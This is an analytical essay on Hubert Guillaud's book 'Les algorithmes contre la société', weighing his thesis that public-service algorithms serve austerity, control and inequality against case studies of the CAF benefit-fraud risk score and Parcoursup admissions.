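# Hubert Guillaud's "Les algorithmes contre la société": thesis, structure and case studies

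## The author, the book's structure and its sources

*Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society") is an essay by the French journalist Hubert Guillaud, published in 2025 by La Fabrique, a radical-left press in Paris. Guillaud argues that the algorithms used in public services and social life enforce austerity, control and inequality instead of serving the people whose files they process. Austerity here means holding down public spending on benefits, staff and places in public services. The French systems most relevant to his argument handle family benefits, university admission and job seekers.

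### Fixed rules and scores

An algorithm is a set of rules, usually run by a computer, that turns data about a person or case into a result such as an amount, a rank or a decision. ANAS, the French association of social workers, compares it to a recipe, and adds that a cook who follows every step can still ruin dinner if they don't understand water and fire. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, defined a public algorithm more broadly as any system that automates actions or results, even partially. By that definition, the state has used algorithms for sixty years to calculate benefits and taxes.

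Those old systems mostly apply fixed rules. For example, a hypothetical benefit might top up a single adult's income to 900 euros a month. Someone who earned 500 euros gets 400, and someone who earned 950 gets nothing. Claimants can redo the sum themselves, and if the office pays 350 euros instead of 400, they can cite the written rule. Other people's files don't affect the amount. The rule may be harsh, because someone chose to set the limit at 900 euros rather than 1,000, and the income data may be wrong, but it is still possible to check whether the computer applied the rule correctly.

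A score is a number computed from a person's data and used to rank, select or flag that person. Suppose a benefits office takes past files in which inspectors found an overpayment, looks for traits that went with overpayments, gives each trait a weight, and adds up the weights for every current claimant. One woman scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means only that her file resembles the files of people who owed money, and she may owe nothing. Whether she is checked depends on a cut-off that the office picks. If it has 10,000 files and enough inspectors for 200 checks, it will check the 200 claimants with the highest scores. With half the inspectors, it would check only the top 100, and the claimants ranked 101st to 200th would be left alone although nothing about them had changed. Using scores to choose whom an administration will check is called targeting.

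Ranking applicants for scarce places also depends on other people. The speaker at the Assemblée nationale put Parcoursup, the national platform for applying to higher education, among the systems that match supply with demand. An applicant with the same marks may get in one year and not the next, because different people applied. A committee can also set the weights for such a ranking by hand, without statistics from past files, so the distinction between rules and scores is not the same as the one between simple programs and machine learning. One office can easily use both, a rule to make payments and then a score to check them. The distinction matters when judging any broad criticism of "algorithms", because a complaint about a fixed rule is usually a complaint about the law behind it, whereas a score can be wrong about someone even when the law is fine.

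### Guillaud's path to the subject

Guillaud was for many years editor-in-chief of InternetActu, an online magazine about digital technology and its social effects, and worked as an expert at the Fing, a French think tank in the same field. He now writes for the site Dans les algorithmes ("In the algorithms"), where he was still publishing in December 2026. His work is based largely on reading, and a typical article recounts one new book at length, often one not translated into French, with his own comments.

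A good example is *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (2026), Guillaud's long review of *Algorithmic Realism*, a manual by the American researcher Ben Green. Green had worked as a data scientist for several American cities. In Memphis he helped build tools for finding homes to renovate, which fell out of use once the team that built them left. In Boston he was asked to help ambulances arrive faster. He found in the data that most trips did not necessarily respond to a medical emergency. People needed social services, which the crews were in no position to provide but ended up providing anyway. These calls clustered in certain districts and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. Green proposed a dedicated community team rather than the obvious project, a better way of distributing ambulances across the city. The team gave those callers better help and freed ambulances for urgent cases.

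Guillaud adds his own claim, which his site keeps repeating, that calculations are more often faulty than not. He supports this claim about frequency there with Green's diagnosis of how data scientists work, not with a count. The Boston story fits the claim a little awkwardly, because data analysis did well in Boston and showed that the city needed a team more than it needed an algorithm. The remark dates from a year after the book, so it would be unfair to treat it as the book's premise.

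Guillaud's politics were plain well before 2025. Aurélien Berthier (2021) interviewed him for a Belgian popular-education organisation and introduced the conversation with a list that ran from school placement and Covid measures to social benefits and platform work. Berthier called all of this a "délire calculatoire" (a frenzy of calculation) and saw in it a deep symbiosis between the neoliberal and digital projects. That wording is Berthier's own, but in a follow-up question he attributed to Guillaud the position that the digital project cannot belong to the left, and asked whether the fight should then be for a less digital life.

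A year later, Guillaud explained the economic side in his own words in an interview with Souveraine Tech, *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022). Asked what the world was chasing with all its new tools, he answered that it was money, as always. He said that digital technology spreads only because it allows new economies of scale, and that the purpose of connecting everything (accounts to orders, finance to logistics) is to increase competitiveness further.

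Guillaud (2026) continues that line of thought in *Dans le capitalisme des mots*, a review of the researcher Frédéric Kaplan's *Dealers de mots*. He takes up Kaplan's idea of "linguistic capitalism", from a 2011 article. Google first ranked pages by their words, then auctioned the words to advertisers. Makers of language models have since gathered texts, preferably without paying for them, and sell the people who wrote them the capacity to write.

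All of this concerns firms, but a family benefit office sells nothing. For the argument to apply to the state, another motive has to take the place of profit. By 2018, Guillaud had identified a possible one in the desire to save public money.

### "L'austérité est un algorithme"

On 6 February 2018, InternetActu published Guillaud's article "L'austérité est un algorithme" ("Austerity is an algorithm"). Its title links austerity and algorithms, as the thesis of his book did seven years later. ANAS, the French association of social workers, cites the article in its essay on "algocracy", or rule by algorithm.

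The article was also well timed, appearing four months after the French government launched a reform plan, Action Publique 2022, in October 2017. Tréguer, writing on the automation of French bureaucracy, connects the plan with a goal of not replacing nearly 50,000 civil servants by 2022, and describes the "digital state" as a state on its way to automation. The figure supports the austerity theme, since the same programme combined staff cuts with more software. It does not show whether the government bought software in order to cut staff, or cut staff for other reasons and bought software to cope. The software is an instrument of austerity in a strong sense only in the first case.

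Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, the best-known American work on the same subject, had just come out, in January 2018. Its subtitle refers to high-tech tools that "profile, police, and punish the poor". The book has three main case studies. Indiana automated its process for deciding welfare eligibility, and people lost benefits over missing documents. Los Angeles ranked homeless people for a supply of housing far too small for them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used a statistical model to estimate the risk that a child would suffer abuse or neglect. The cases fit the distinction between rules and scores. Indiana's trouble lay in applying eligibility rules, while Los Angeles used scores to ration housing and Allegheny County used them to predict harm.

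Reviewers admired the reporting in Eubanks's book. *The Unfeeling State* calls the book amazing and full of good stories about poor men, women and children whose dealings with social services pass through online forms, formulas and "life-altering verdicts rendered by computers". Its reviewer is grateful that Eubanks attaches real names to a dry subject. *Computers Can't Override America's Antipathy Towards the Poor* (2020), another scholarly review, published in the *European Journal of Sociology*, has a title that is close to an objection. If the hostility predates the computers, removing them would leave it in place. The same difficulty applies to any thesis that sets algorithms "against society", including Guillaud's.

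The 2018 article may have discussed Eubanks. It appeared a few weeks after her book, and she is the kind of author Guillaud likes to present to French readers. But ANAS's note lists only the article's title, author, date and outlet, so Eubanks's influence on the austerity theme is no more than a reasonable guess.

### The 2025 book

La Fabrique has posted the contents page and introduction of some of its titles, including Régnauld's *La sommation technologique* (2026), but no such sample of Guillaud's book turned up, nor any review or table of contents. Only the book's author, title, publisher, year and general thesis can therefore be stated. Its exact publication date, its length, the order and argument of its chapters, and its bibliography are unconfirmed.

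Judging by its publisher and Guillaud's journalism, the book is meant for general readers on the left. La Fabrique sells political essays to that public, and Guillaud's journalism requires no technical training. The book belongs to the French current of technology criticism known as "technocritique", which treats technical choices as political choices open to dispute. Its potential readership has probably grown since publication. In *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme*, Prévost (2026) presents 2026 as the year in which protest against AI and data centres became mainstream in Western countries too, and urges the left to take up the cause before the presidential election.

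Within this current, Guillaud's own position is less fixed than the title of his book suggests. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech* (2026), he reviewed Régnauld's essay and praised it for rejecting the simplifications of both right and left, and for getting past the helplessness that both boosters and enemies of technology produce. A month later, in the editorial *IA : un conflit de classe* (2026), he divided attitudes to AI by social class, with supporters at the top and opponents at the bottom. He concedes in the first line that his reading of the world is sometimes "un peu binaire" (a bit binary). He leads with what he has noticed in the many circles he moves in, which is a fair start for an editorial but thin support for a claim about how opinion divides by class. Both texts are later than the book, but they suggest that readers should check whether each of his general statements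 rests on a document or an impression.

The book's sources can only be inferred from what was available by 2025 to a writer with Guillaud's habits. He most likely drew on English-language books; in 2019, for example, he wrote at length about Green's earlier *The Smart Enough City*. He probably also drew on social science. His review of Green's new manual points French readers to the political scientist James Scott on how states narrow their field of vision, and to Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star on classification, both available in French before 2025. Some of the books he has reviewed since came out too late to be sources: *Algorithmic Realism* in October 2026, and *Auditing AI*, a short introduction by eleven specialists, also in 2026. In *Auditer l'IA* (2026), Guillaud worries that audits have become the main way of regulating AI and may end up as the only one.

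Guillaud could also draw on official reports. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman for citizens' rights, published *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) a few months before the book. In it, the ombudsman describes how algorithms and AI are transforming public services and the work of the officials who run them, asks what rights users have, and sets out risks to watch and recommendations. The report is a useful check on a polemical essay because the ombudsman has no stake in technology criticism but shares some of the essay's concerns.

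The book's sources also include journalists and campaigners. The speaker at the Assemblée nationale complained that the administrations which buy, develop or use these systems publish very little information about them. Where that is true, anyone who wants to know how a French office scores its claimants depends on people who have managed to obtain the documents, and those people are often the office's opponents. Critics choose which systems to investigate and seldom start with the ones that work well, so a book that relies on their investigations can be right about every case it describes and still give a poor idea of how common the problems are.

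## The argument: how calculation serves austerity, control and inequality

Guillaud thinks these systems' failures follow from what offices use them for. If he is right, how often they fail matters less. He made the case at length in two interviews before the book, *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible* (Berthier, 2021) and a 2022 conversation with Souveraine Tech. It is unconfirmed whether the book follows the same steps. His points are scattered through the interviews, but together they form a chain that begins with a budget and ends with a person who can't get an answer.

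### From a budget to a cut-off

Guillaud told Berthier that people who talk about efficiency too often mean only lower costs. He would judge a welfare service by its generosity and the number of people it reaches, rather than by the overpayments it recovers. Managers who count recovered overpayments need criteria for finding them, but they overlook people who never applied for benefits they qualified for, because those people cost the service nothing.

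An office needs data to apply its criteria, and it uses the data it has. Guillaud insists that turning an information sheet into a database changes its nature, not just its medium. An official reads a sheet to learn about one person. With a database, the office can sort everybody, cross-match files and run calculations, and Guillaud thinks officials then forget that the entries stand for people. Some of what matters can't be recorded in a database (his examples are justice and liberty). Other relevant information was never entered, so a missed declaration looks the same whether the claimant was lying or in hospital.

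The office can now compute scores and rank people. Summarising the researcher Kate Crawford, author of a critical atlas of the AI industry, Guillaud says that calculations have goals and are not objective. A risk score, for example, reflects what the office set out to find.

The budget also affects the cut-off, which moves with the number of inspectors. This is the most important link in the argument because it makes a decision about spending look like a finding about individuals. Unfortunately, Guillaud says very little about cut-offs in either interview.

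Claimants and staff then lose control of the process. Guillaud fears that claimants will get explanations too partial to be useful and transparency that nobody can follow because the calculation keeps changing. He says users mostly want a dialogue but risk getting endless processing instead. He says less about staff, but Constantinidis (2025) quotes Dominique Grégoire, data protection officer at Forem, Wallonia's public employment service, who asked in 2024 whether the person who has to make the decision is really entirely free to make it. An official who has five minutes per file and sees a high score on the screen may not be free in practice. Human intervention, meaning an official's real check of an algorithm's result or decision on it, takes time that a tight budget removes.

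Guillaud supports some of these links much better than others. He backs the link between efficiency and cost with everyday examples: an online yoga class is cheaper than one in a rented room, and a banking app is cheaper than thousands of advisers and their branches. He also gives reasons for thinking that a database changes how an office sees people. But he mostly assumes the motive. He told Berthier that automation in benefits exists above all to reduce the number of beneficiaries, which is a claim about what ministers and managers intended, and he cited no budget target or internal memo for it. He did cite an estimate by the charity Secours catholique that non-take-up of benefits averages 30%, which is consistent with his claim but equally consistent with neglect. He also assumes more than he argues about appeals. A decision is harder to contest if nobody can explain it, but the interviews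 don't examine how appeals work.

### Three separate harms

Guillaud tends to run austerity, control and inequality together. They can come apart, and an office could easily cause one without the others.

His best example of austerity is housing benefit. Offices used to calculate entitlements yearly, and he complains that they now recalculate this one every three months. Someone who needs 150 or 200 euros a month to pay the rent can no longer plan ahead. The office applies a fixed rule to more recent data, without scoring claimants. More recent data can also help them, for instance by raising the payment of someone who has just lost a job. So frequent recalculation makes payments less predictable, but whether it saves money depends on the rule.

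Control comes from joining files together. Guillaud told Souveraine Tech that surveillance had been a real but distant threat, and that the greater problem was now the control that files make possible. In the earlier interview he cited the sociologist Vincent Dubois, whose *Contrôler les assistés* describes French public services exchanging more and more information to check claimants. One service's mistake can then spread to the next, as Guillaud illustrates with the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud. This kind of control does not require a tight budget, since a rich state could pay its claimants well and still watch them closely.

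On inequality, Guillaud objects mainly to the state's choice of whom to target with its algorithms. He told Berthier that France builds systems to hunt for fraud among the poorest but none to hunt for tax evasion, although he put benefit fraud at between 1 and 10 billion euros and tax fraud at 100 billion or more. The contrast is effective but exaggerated, because the French tax administration has used data mining to choose files for audit since 2014. He is more convincing when he asks why the state doesn't build systems that help people claim what it owes them. He also calls AI deeply conservative because it relies on past data. For example, if inspectors spent ten years looking mainly at one group, most of the recorded errors will come from that group.

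### An office with 1,000 checks

An invented example, not taken from the book, illustrates the mechanism. A benefits office has 100,000 claimants and enough staff to check 1,000 files. Lone parents make up 20,000 of the claimants, and 10% of their files contain an error, compared with 5% for the other 80,000. That makes 2,000 files with errors among lone parents and 4,000 among everyone else. The office can pick files at random or check only those of lone parents.

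| | Random checks | All checks on lone parents |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | about 60 | about 100 |
| People checked who have no error | about 940 | about 900 |
| A lone parent's chance of a check | 1% | 5% |
| Anyone else's chance of a check | 1% | 0% |

A manager would see targeting as an improvement, with 40 more errors found and 40 fewer wasted checks. The 18,000 lone parents whose files are correct would not, because inspectors check about 180 of them under random selection and 900 under targeting. For the 76,000 other people with correct files, checks fall from 760 to none. Targeting slightly reduces the total burden on people who did nothing wrong, but moves all of it onto lone parents. It also leaves 4,000 of the 6,000 errors in files that inspectors will not open.

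The office's statistics are exactly right and its data isn't prejudiced, yet a lone parent with a perfect file is still five times as likely to face a check as before. This is the best support for Guillaud's view that mistakes are not the only problem. The situation may also get worse with time, because if the office builds next year's score from this year's findings, all 100 errors on record will belong to lone parents.

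The arithmetic can't settle whether the fivefold difference is unfair. That depends partly on what a check involves, which might be a letter asking for one payslip or two months without benefits, and on the size of the errors, which might be 20 euros or 2,000. The errors might even be in the office's favour. If the 100 errors were underpayments, the same targeting would help lone parents. We also can't tell from the numbers why lone parents make more errors. If a badly designed form is to blame, a better form might do more good than either way of choosing files.

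Real scores are also more detailed than this one. Olcina (2026) reports in *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour choisir les demandeurs d'emploi à contrôler* that in July 2026 France Travail, the public employment service, was testing a system that uses 26 variables to choose which job seekers to check first. More variables might let an office find more errors without directing every check at one group. They might also select much the same people in a less obvious way, and nobody can tell which is happening without results broken down by group.

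### Why better calculation would not be enough

Guillaud's clearest example here is the sorting of secondary-school pupils. The people who design sorting methods keep proposing refinements, such as comparing a pupil's average with the class average so that the mark better reflects the pupil's level. Guillaud told Berthier that this pursuit of "justice calculatoire" (justice by calculation) may not produce any justice.

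The point is easiest to defend where places are scarce. If 300 pupils apply for 100 places, every formula turns away 200, and a better formula only changes which 200. That difference matters a great deal to the pupils, and Guillaud passes over it rather quickly. His larger worry is that debate about the formula replaces debate about the number of places, and that political reform could come to consist only of changes to calculations.

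He also argues, again following Crawford, that bias and interpretation are inherent in systems of calculation. This more philosophical reason seems weaker. If every calculation is biased, an official with a paper file presumably is too, so one still has to ask which treats people worse. The argument also makes correction sound more futile than it is. An office that checks its evidence before accusing a family of fraud is still calculating, but that check would have made a difference to the Dutch families.

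The political scientist Steve Jacob, who works in Quebec, starts from a similar observation but reaches a different conclusion. Université Laval (2025) reports his warning that people too often focus on a single stage of an AI project and assume that removing the bias there is enough. He recommends considering bias at every stage, from the choice of the problem to the years after launch. Jacob expects responsible use to be hard work, while Guillaud doubts that the work can succeed as long as the purpose stays the same. Their positions may be closer than they look, because an office that thinks honestly about which problem it wants to solve might decide that it needs more staff or a shorter form rather than an AI system.

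Guillaud also makes the practical argument that criticism and legal limits have a poor record. He says even official reports find that video surveillance has very small effects for its cost, yet it has kept spreading. French law allows the police to use facial recognition only in cases of "absolute necessity", but by the count he cites they use it more than 1,000 times a day. Opening up the code doesn't reassure him either, because he worries about the effect of a calculation, whoever can inspect it. He was still sceptical of such checks in December 2026, when he warned that auditing might lose its force the more regulators rely on it. But these are examples of weak enforcement, which can be an argument for stronger enforcement. To show that correction fails in principle, he needs the case of the 300 pupils, which covers rationing but not simple mistakes.

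### From the state to firms

In the 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech, Guillaud applied much the same reasoning to business. Delivery platforms classify their riders as self-employed, which saves them social contributions, and then measure working time and movements in as much detail as they can. He says the price of a delivery has collapsed and riders don't know what the customer pays. In shops, software combines daily sales, local footfall and the weather to forecast the day's takings, order stock and set staffing to the hour. Firms also buy data from brokers to combine with their own, which Guillaud compares to public bodies giving one another access to their files.

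As at the benefits office, somebody wants to cut a cost, measures what is easy to measure, and leaves the people affected with less information than before. But shoppers can often go elsewhere, whereas claimants can't choose a different family benefits office. Workers are somewhere in between, depending on what other jobs they can find.

Guillaud doesn't discuss hiring or credit in these interviews, and prices come up mainly in connection with deliveries, so it is unconfirmed whether the book extends its thesis to all three. The chain of argument would fit hiring best. Hiring is much like allocating benefits, because a firm with 500 applications and time for ten interviews needs a ranking and a cut-off. A bank has no fixed number of loans to refuse, and rejects applicants when it expects losses to outweigh the interest. Personalised pricing may have no cut-off at all, since everyone can buy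 and some people just pay more. Lending and pricing therefore fit the simpler argument Guillaud offered in 2022, that firms use digital technology to find new sources of profit, better than one that starts from a limited budget.

### How closely neoliberalism and digital technology are joined

For Guillaud, the link between the firm and the benefits office is neoliberalism, roughly the policy of extending markets and competition while holding down public spending. In 2021 he told Berthier that digital tools and processes had become the very lever of neoliberalism, wording hardly milder than Berthier's talk of a symbiosis.

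Guillaud seems to hold two different views of digital technology. Sometimes he says it is porous "by nature" and makes it easy to join up powers that ought to stay separate. On that view, no change of government would help much. At other times he says that capitalism and neoliberalism have taken hold in technical systems and developed their own logic there, which implies that other political forces could replace them. He relies on this second view at the end of the interview, when he calls for a left-wing programme that would make digital technology serve social justice instead of austerity. Yet a few pages earlier he dismissed the movement for an alternative digital technology as reformism that had changed nothing.

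The second view fits the history better, because the French state was already calculating benefits and taxes by computer sixty years ago. Guillaud also seems to have moved towards it. In September 2026 he classed the opponents of technology under a "moralist drift" and recommended a democratic criticism tied to particular situations, which is more consistent with reorienting technology than with refusing it.

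In a later interview by Berthier, *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, the Quebec scholars Jonathan Martineau and Jonathan Durand Folco give a different account. They see algorithmic capitalism as a new phase that is replacing a faltering neoliberalism, and they point to the years after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when technology companies overtook the big extractive and financial firms in profitability and market value. If they are right, the link between these systems and austerity may be only temporary, and governments could go on scoring people long after they stop cutting budgets.

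## The case studies: family benefits, university admission and job seekers

It is unconfirmed whether the book covers family benefits, university admission and job seekers. Guillaud discussed benefits and the sorting of pupils with Berthier, but his conclusions about the employment service are unconfirmed. Outsiders also know little about how the employment service picks people to check, whereas the benefit offices now publish the weights in their formula.

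### Family benefits: the CAF risk score

In France, 101 local offices called CAF (caisses d'allocations familiales) pay family allowances, housing benefit, disability benefit, a minimum income called the RSA, and the prime d'activité, which tops up low wages. The CNAF, the national fund that heads them, designs their scoring model. The offices pay 13.8 million households a month, according to the CNAF's technical note on the model, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

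Benefit amounts depend largely on what households declare about their income, partner, children and rent, and mistakes are common. Every year the CNAF has 6,000 randomly chosen files checked. In the samples for 2022 and 2023, 18% of files contained an overpayment of at least 600 euros that had lasted at least six months.

The risk score estimates how likely a file is to contain an overpayment of that kind. The offices compute it every month for every household, and inspectors receive a list with the highest scores first. They may depart from the list, for instance to plan a practical route for home visits.

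The CNAF uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which each trait multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number. Since March 2025, the offices have filled in most income figures themselves for people on the RSA or the prime d'activité, so the CNAF currently combines two formulas. One covers the months before that change and will disappear by March 2027. The table gives some of the multipliers and, for each situation, the share of randomly checked files that contained a large, lasting overpayment.

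| Household's situation | Multiplier before pre-filling | Multiplier after pre-filling | Files with such an overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Prime d'activité above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| RSA above 560 euros a month | 1.8 | not used | 37% |
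| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

Suppose a household starts with a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9. Beginning to receive more than 250 euros of prime d'activité multiplies those odds by 2.6, a rise in total benefits from under 200 euros to between 200 and 1,400 by 1.8, and a child living at home passing 19 by 2.1. Together, these changes raise the odds almost tenfold and the estimated risk to 52%, even though nobody in the household has made a mistake yet.

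Some of these multipliers reflect difficult rules. People on the prime d'activité have to declare many kinds of income every three months, and the CNAF says they often misunderstand what to include. Other multipliers result from the CNAF's decision to define a serious error in euros. An overpayment of 600 euros over six months averages 100 euros a month, which is hard to reach for a household that receives only 150 a month. The score therefore rose with the size of the benefit, and so to some extent with need.

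The target also leaves out underpayments, although a quarter of the money that checks correct is owed to claimants. The CNAF says this is because only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. That is a decent reason for an office that wants each check to make a difference. The CNAF also runs campaigns that use its data to tell people about benefits they could claim, notably the prime d'activité, so Guillaud's complaint that the state doesn't build systems for this is too sweeping.

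### What La Quadrature du Net found, and what the CNAF changed

Most of the criticism concerns an older formula, which the CNAF designed in 2018 and the offices used from late 2019 until the new one replaced it in January 2026. Two claimants' collectives, Stop Contrôles and Changer de Cap, alerted the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net to it in 2022, and the association then analysed the source code. Its campaign page, *CAF*, lists poverty, unemployment, minimum benefits and a home in a disadvantaged neighbourhood among the traits that raised a score.

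The MP Catherine Couturier took up the association's report of 27 November 2023 in a written question to the government, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. She described how the program added up coefficients between -0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and one of -0.81 cuts them by more than half. The old weights were therefore about the same size as the new ones.

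A week later, journalists worked through the score of "Juliette", a single mother in her forties who had just been through a check. They asked whether she had a partner, had moved recently or had visited a CAF office that year. As Le Monde's *Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (2023) points out, none of these questions concerns an actual error in her file. The same is true of the 2026 formula.

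La Quadrature du Net's *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* adds that the CNAF trained the old model to detect overpayments, not fraud. The CNAF agrees that errors are the target. In 2024, 7% of score-based checks ended in a finding of fraud, which requires intent, so an inspector who treats a high score as a sign of dishonesty will usually be wrong. The campaigners' term "suspicion score" describes how a check may feel more accurately than it describes what the score measures.

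The CNAF excluded gender, nationality and address from the new formula, along with records of earlier checks and of contacts with the office. These exclusions address the complaints about neighbourhoods and office visits. The formula also leaves out disability benefit, which the campaigners say raised the old score, but only because it didn't improve the prediction enough.

A model that leaves out gender can still select more women if it uses related information. For example, the formula for months before pre-filling multiplies the odds by 1.9 if a household has declared maintenance payments, and separated mothers receive most of these. The CNAF says it examined which groups were over-represented among the highest scores and found the criteria justified, but its technical note gives no breakdown by group. The CNAF has promised to monitor actual checks by gender, nationality, age, disability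 and other traits.

Another new variable, which has had too little attention, concerns claimants who correct the income figures that the office fills in for them. If they lower the figures by more than 150 euros a month on average, in at least two quarterly declarations, and no specialist unit has verified the corrections, the multiplier is 2.9, as high as any in the table. Some of these people will be hiding income, but others will have spotted a mistake in their employer's data, and correcting it makes them more likely to be checked.

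Guillaud worries that calculation repeats the prejudices of past decisions, but the CNAF has a good answer on this point. It built the formula from 12,000 files checked at random, not from files that inspectors had picked, and it freezes the weights for several years, so this year's checks don't affect next year's scores. The formula may still concentrate checks on one group, but not through the feedback loop that Guillaud describes.

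### How many checks, and whether the score is necessary

The CNAF's favourite figure is that the score accounts for less than 1% of checks. This is correct and not very informative. The offices made 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 92% of them were automatic comparisons with data from other bodies. The score led to 166,000, or 6.5% of the 2.5 million that staff carried out, according to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press kit. Among home visits and other on-site checks, the most intrusive kind, the CNAF puts the share at 46%. (It also says that a third of score-based checks took place on site, which would make the share about 60%, so the figures don't quite fit together.)

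In a year, then, roughly one household in 83 goes through a check because of its score. All 13.8 million have one.

In September 2024 the CNAF's director did not answer a request to abandon the scoring, which under French law counts as a refusal. Fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to annul that refusal, relying on data protection law and the ban on discrimination. Amnesty International (2024) has posted their application in English, and ANAS, the social workers' association, the French original. Ten more joined the case later, as La Quadrature du Net announced. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled.

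The law allows an office to treat people differently based on a sensitive trait if it has a legitimate aim and its means are necessary and appropriate. Hardly anyone denies that paying the right amount is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about necessity. The CNAF argues that scoring is necessary "dans un contexte de ressources humaines limitées" (in a context of limited human resources).

Judging that requires knowing how many more overpayments inspectors find with the score than without it. The CNAF plans to compare the new model with random selection and with simply checking the households that receive the most money. If checking those households worked nearly as well, the case for scoring millions of people every month would look weak. Random selection is a fairly demanding comparison, since 18% of files picked by chance contain the kind of overpayment that the CNAF is looking for.

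Pre-filled declarations may do more than any score to prevent errors. The CNAF expects them to reduce wrong payments of the RSA and the prime d'activité considerably. Employers and social security bodies send the data. Guillaud treats this exchange of files as a means of control, but it also spares claimants a difficult calculation. However, pre-filling has made many of the old checks pointless, and the CNAF intends to move the inspectors this frees to score-based checks and serious fraud.

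Other exchanges of files fit his description much better. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) went to court over anti-fraud committees that bring together police and welfare bodies. The association says the police use them to trigger several thousand CAF checks a year without having to give a reason. A former inspector told it that colleagues commonly phoned police contacts to ask what the files held on a claimant, and noted number plates outside the homes of claimants who said they lived alone. The police select people on a hunch rather than a score, and a hunch is arguably a worse basis for a check than a published formula.

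The score is better evidence of inequality than of the other two harms in Guillaud's thesis, austerity and control. The CNAF acknowledges that the score selects low-income households for checks more often than better-off ones, though households with no income at all would be checked more often under random selection than under the score. The appeal to limited staff also gives some support to the austerity argument. The police exchanges are stronger evidence of control than the score is.

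### University admission: a national algorithm and local rankings

Parcoursup combines two calculations that public debate often treats as one. Each university course first ranks its own applicants, and the national platform then turns all those rankings into offers.

The national part of Parcoursup uses the well-known Gale–Shapley algorithm. Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist who worked on Parcoursup, explains it as a daily routine in *Algorithmes et transformation des processus des administrations* (2022). In the morning, each course offers its places to the applicants at the top of its list. At noon, each applicant keeps the best offer so far and refuses the rest. The next morning, the courses offer the refused places to the next applicants on their lists.

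If a law course and a history course have one place each and both rank Ana above Ben, both make Ana an offer. If she chooses history, the law course offers its place to Ben. The history course hasn't passed him over for someone it ranked lower, and the method guarantees the same for every applicant, however many courses and applicants there are. This guarantee is the method's attraction, but it holds whatever the rankings are like. If a course has ranked people badly, the national algorithm will still carry out its ranking.

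In the textbook version, applicants submit a list of preferences and a computer runs the whole procedure in seconds. Parcoursup applicants instead answer real offers within set deadlines, without ranking their wishes in advance, as the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* explains. Each refusal frees a place for someone else. Applicants can still change their minds, but they have to wait. In 2021 the offers ran from 27 May to 16 July, according to Maudet's *Libération* article *Sélection Parcoursup* (2021).

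### From close marks to a strict order

Small choices matter a great deal in the local rankings, which decide who is near the top of the list. A course head told Maudet that the software does not allow ties. A committee that considers 40 applicants equally good must still rank them from 1 to 40.

In an invented example, a course counts maths for 50%, physics for 30% and French for 20%. Ana has 15, 14 and 12 out of 20 in these subjects, and Ben has 14, 15 and 13. Both average exactly 14.1. If the committee moves five percentage points from maths to physics, Ben leads by 14.15 to 14.05. If it moves five the other way, Ana leads by the same margin. Neither weighting is more correct, and a strict teacher at one school could easily lower a pupil's average by more than this gap of 0.1.

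How much this matters depends on where the two applicants rank. Most courses go some way down their lists as people accept offers elsewhere, so someone ranked 101st for 100 places usually still gets an offer. But at the rank where offers stop, the same tenth of a mark determines whether someone gets in.

Applicants can't easily check any of this. The 2018 law that created Parcoursup requires the ministry to publish the national code but lets selection committees withhold their working documents, including local algorithms. In a reply recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said that every course must give rejected applicants its reasons on request. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the committees' secrecy in 2020, on the ground that protecting a jury's deliberations serves the general interest, but required courses to publish their criteria once admissions are over (*Commentaire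 Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, 2020).

That hasn't satisfied Parcoursup's own ethics committee. Its president, Gilles Roussel, who was also a university president, presented its sixth report on 4 March 2024. He said the committee had asked for more transparent ranking criteria in several earlier reports. News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024) quotes him as saying that many things were possible but had not happened.

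Secrecy matters even more if no one really reads the applications. In August 2017 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, objected to automation in Parcoursup's predecessor, found breaches of the data protection act and gave the ministry formal notice to remedy them. In another reply recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry defends the present system by saying that local tools only help committees to decide and that the review of applications is not fully automated.

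This may be true of the procedure but not of a particular applicant. A committee with 3,000 files can use a spreadsheet to rank them all, discuss only the 200 around the expected cut-off, and sign the list without any human intervention on the other 2,800. It is unconfirmed whether the Défenseur des droits found in 2024 that Parcoursup specifically lacked human intervention, and in how many courses.

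Researchers disagree about how local rankings affect social inequality. *Sélectionner pour mieux régner* (2025), published in the left-wing journal *Multitudes*, compares three of these rankings. It treats them as part of social selection in university admission and examines how much leeway the teachers in charge have. With only three cases, it can show how a ranking is made but not what most courses do.

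An essay in La Vie des idées (2021) is more hopeful, and argues that algorithms can, depending on their settings, reopen selective courses to working-class pupils and pupils from neglected areas. If a committee can see who gets in under each set of weights, it can choose weights that admit more of these pupils. This is a serious objection to Guillaud's doubts about "justice by calculation", even though the number of places stays the same.

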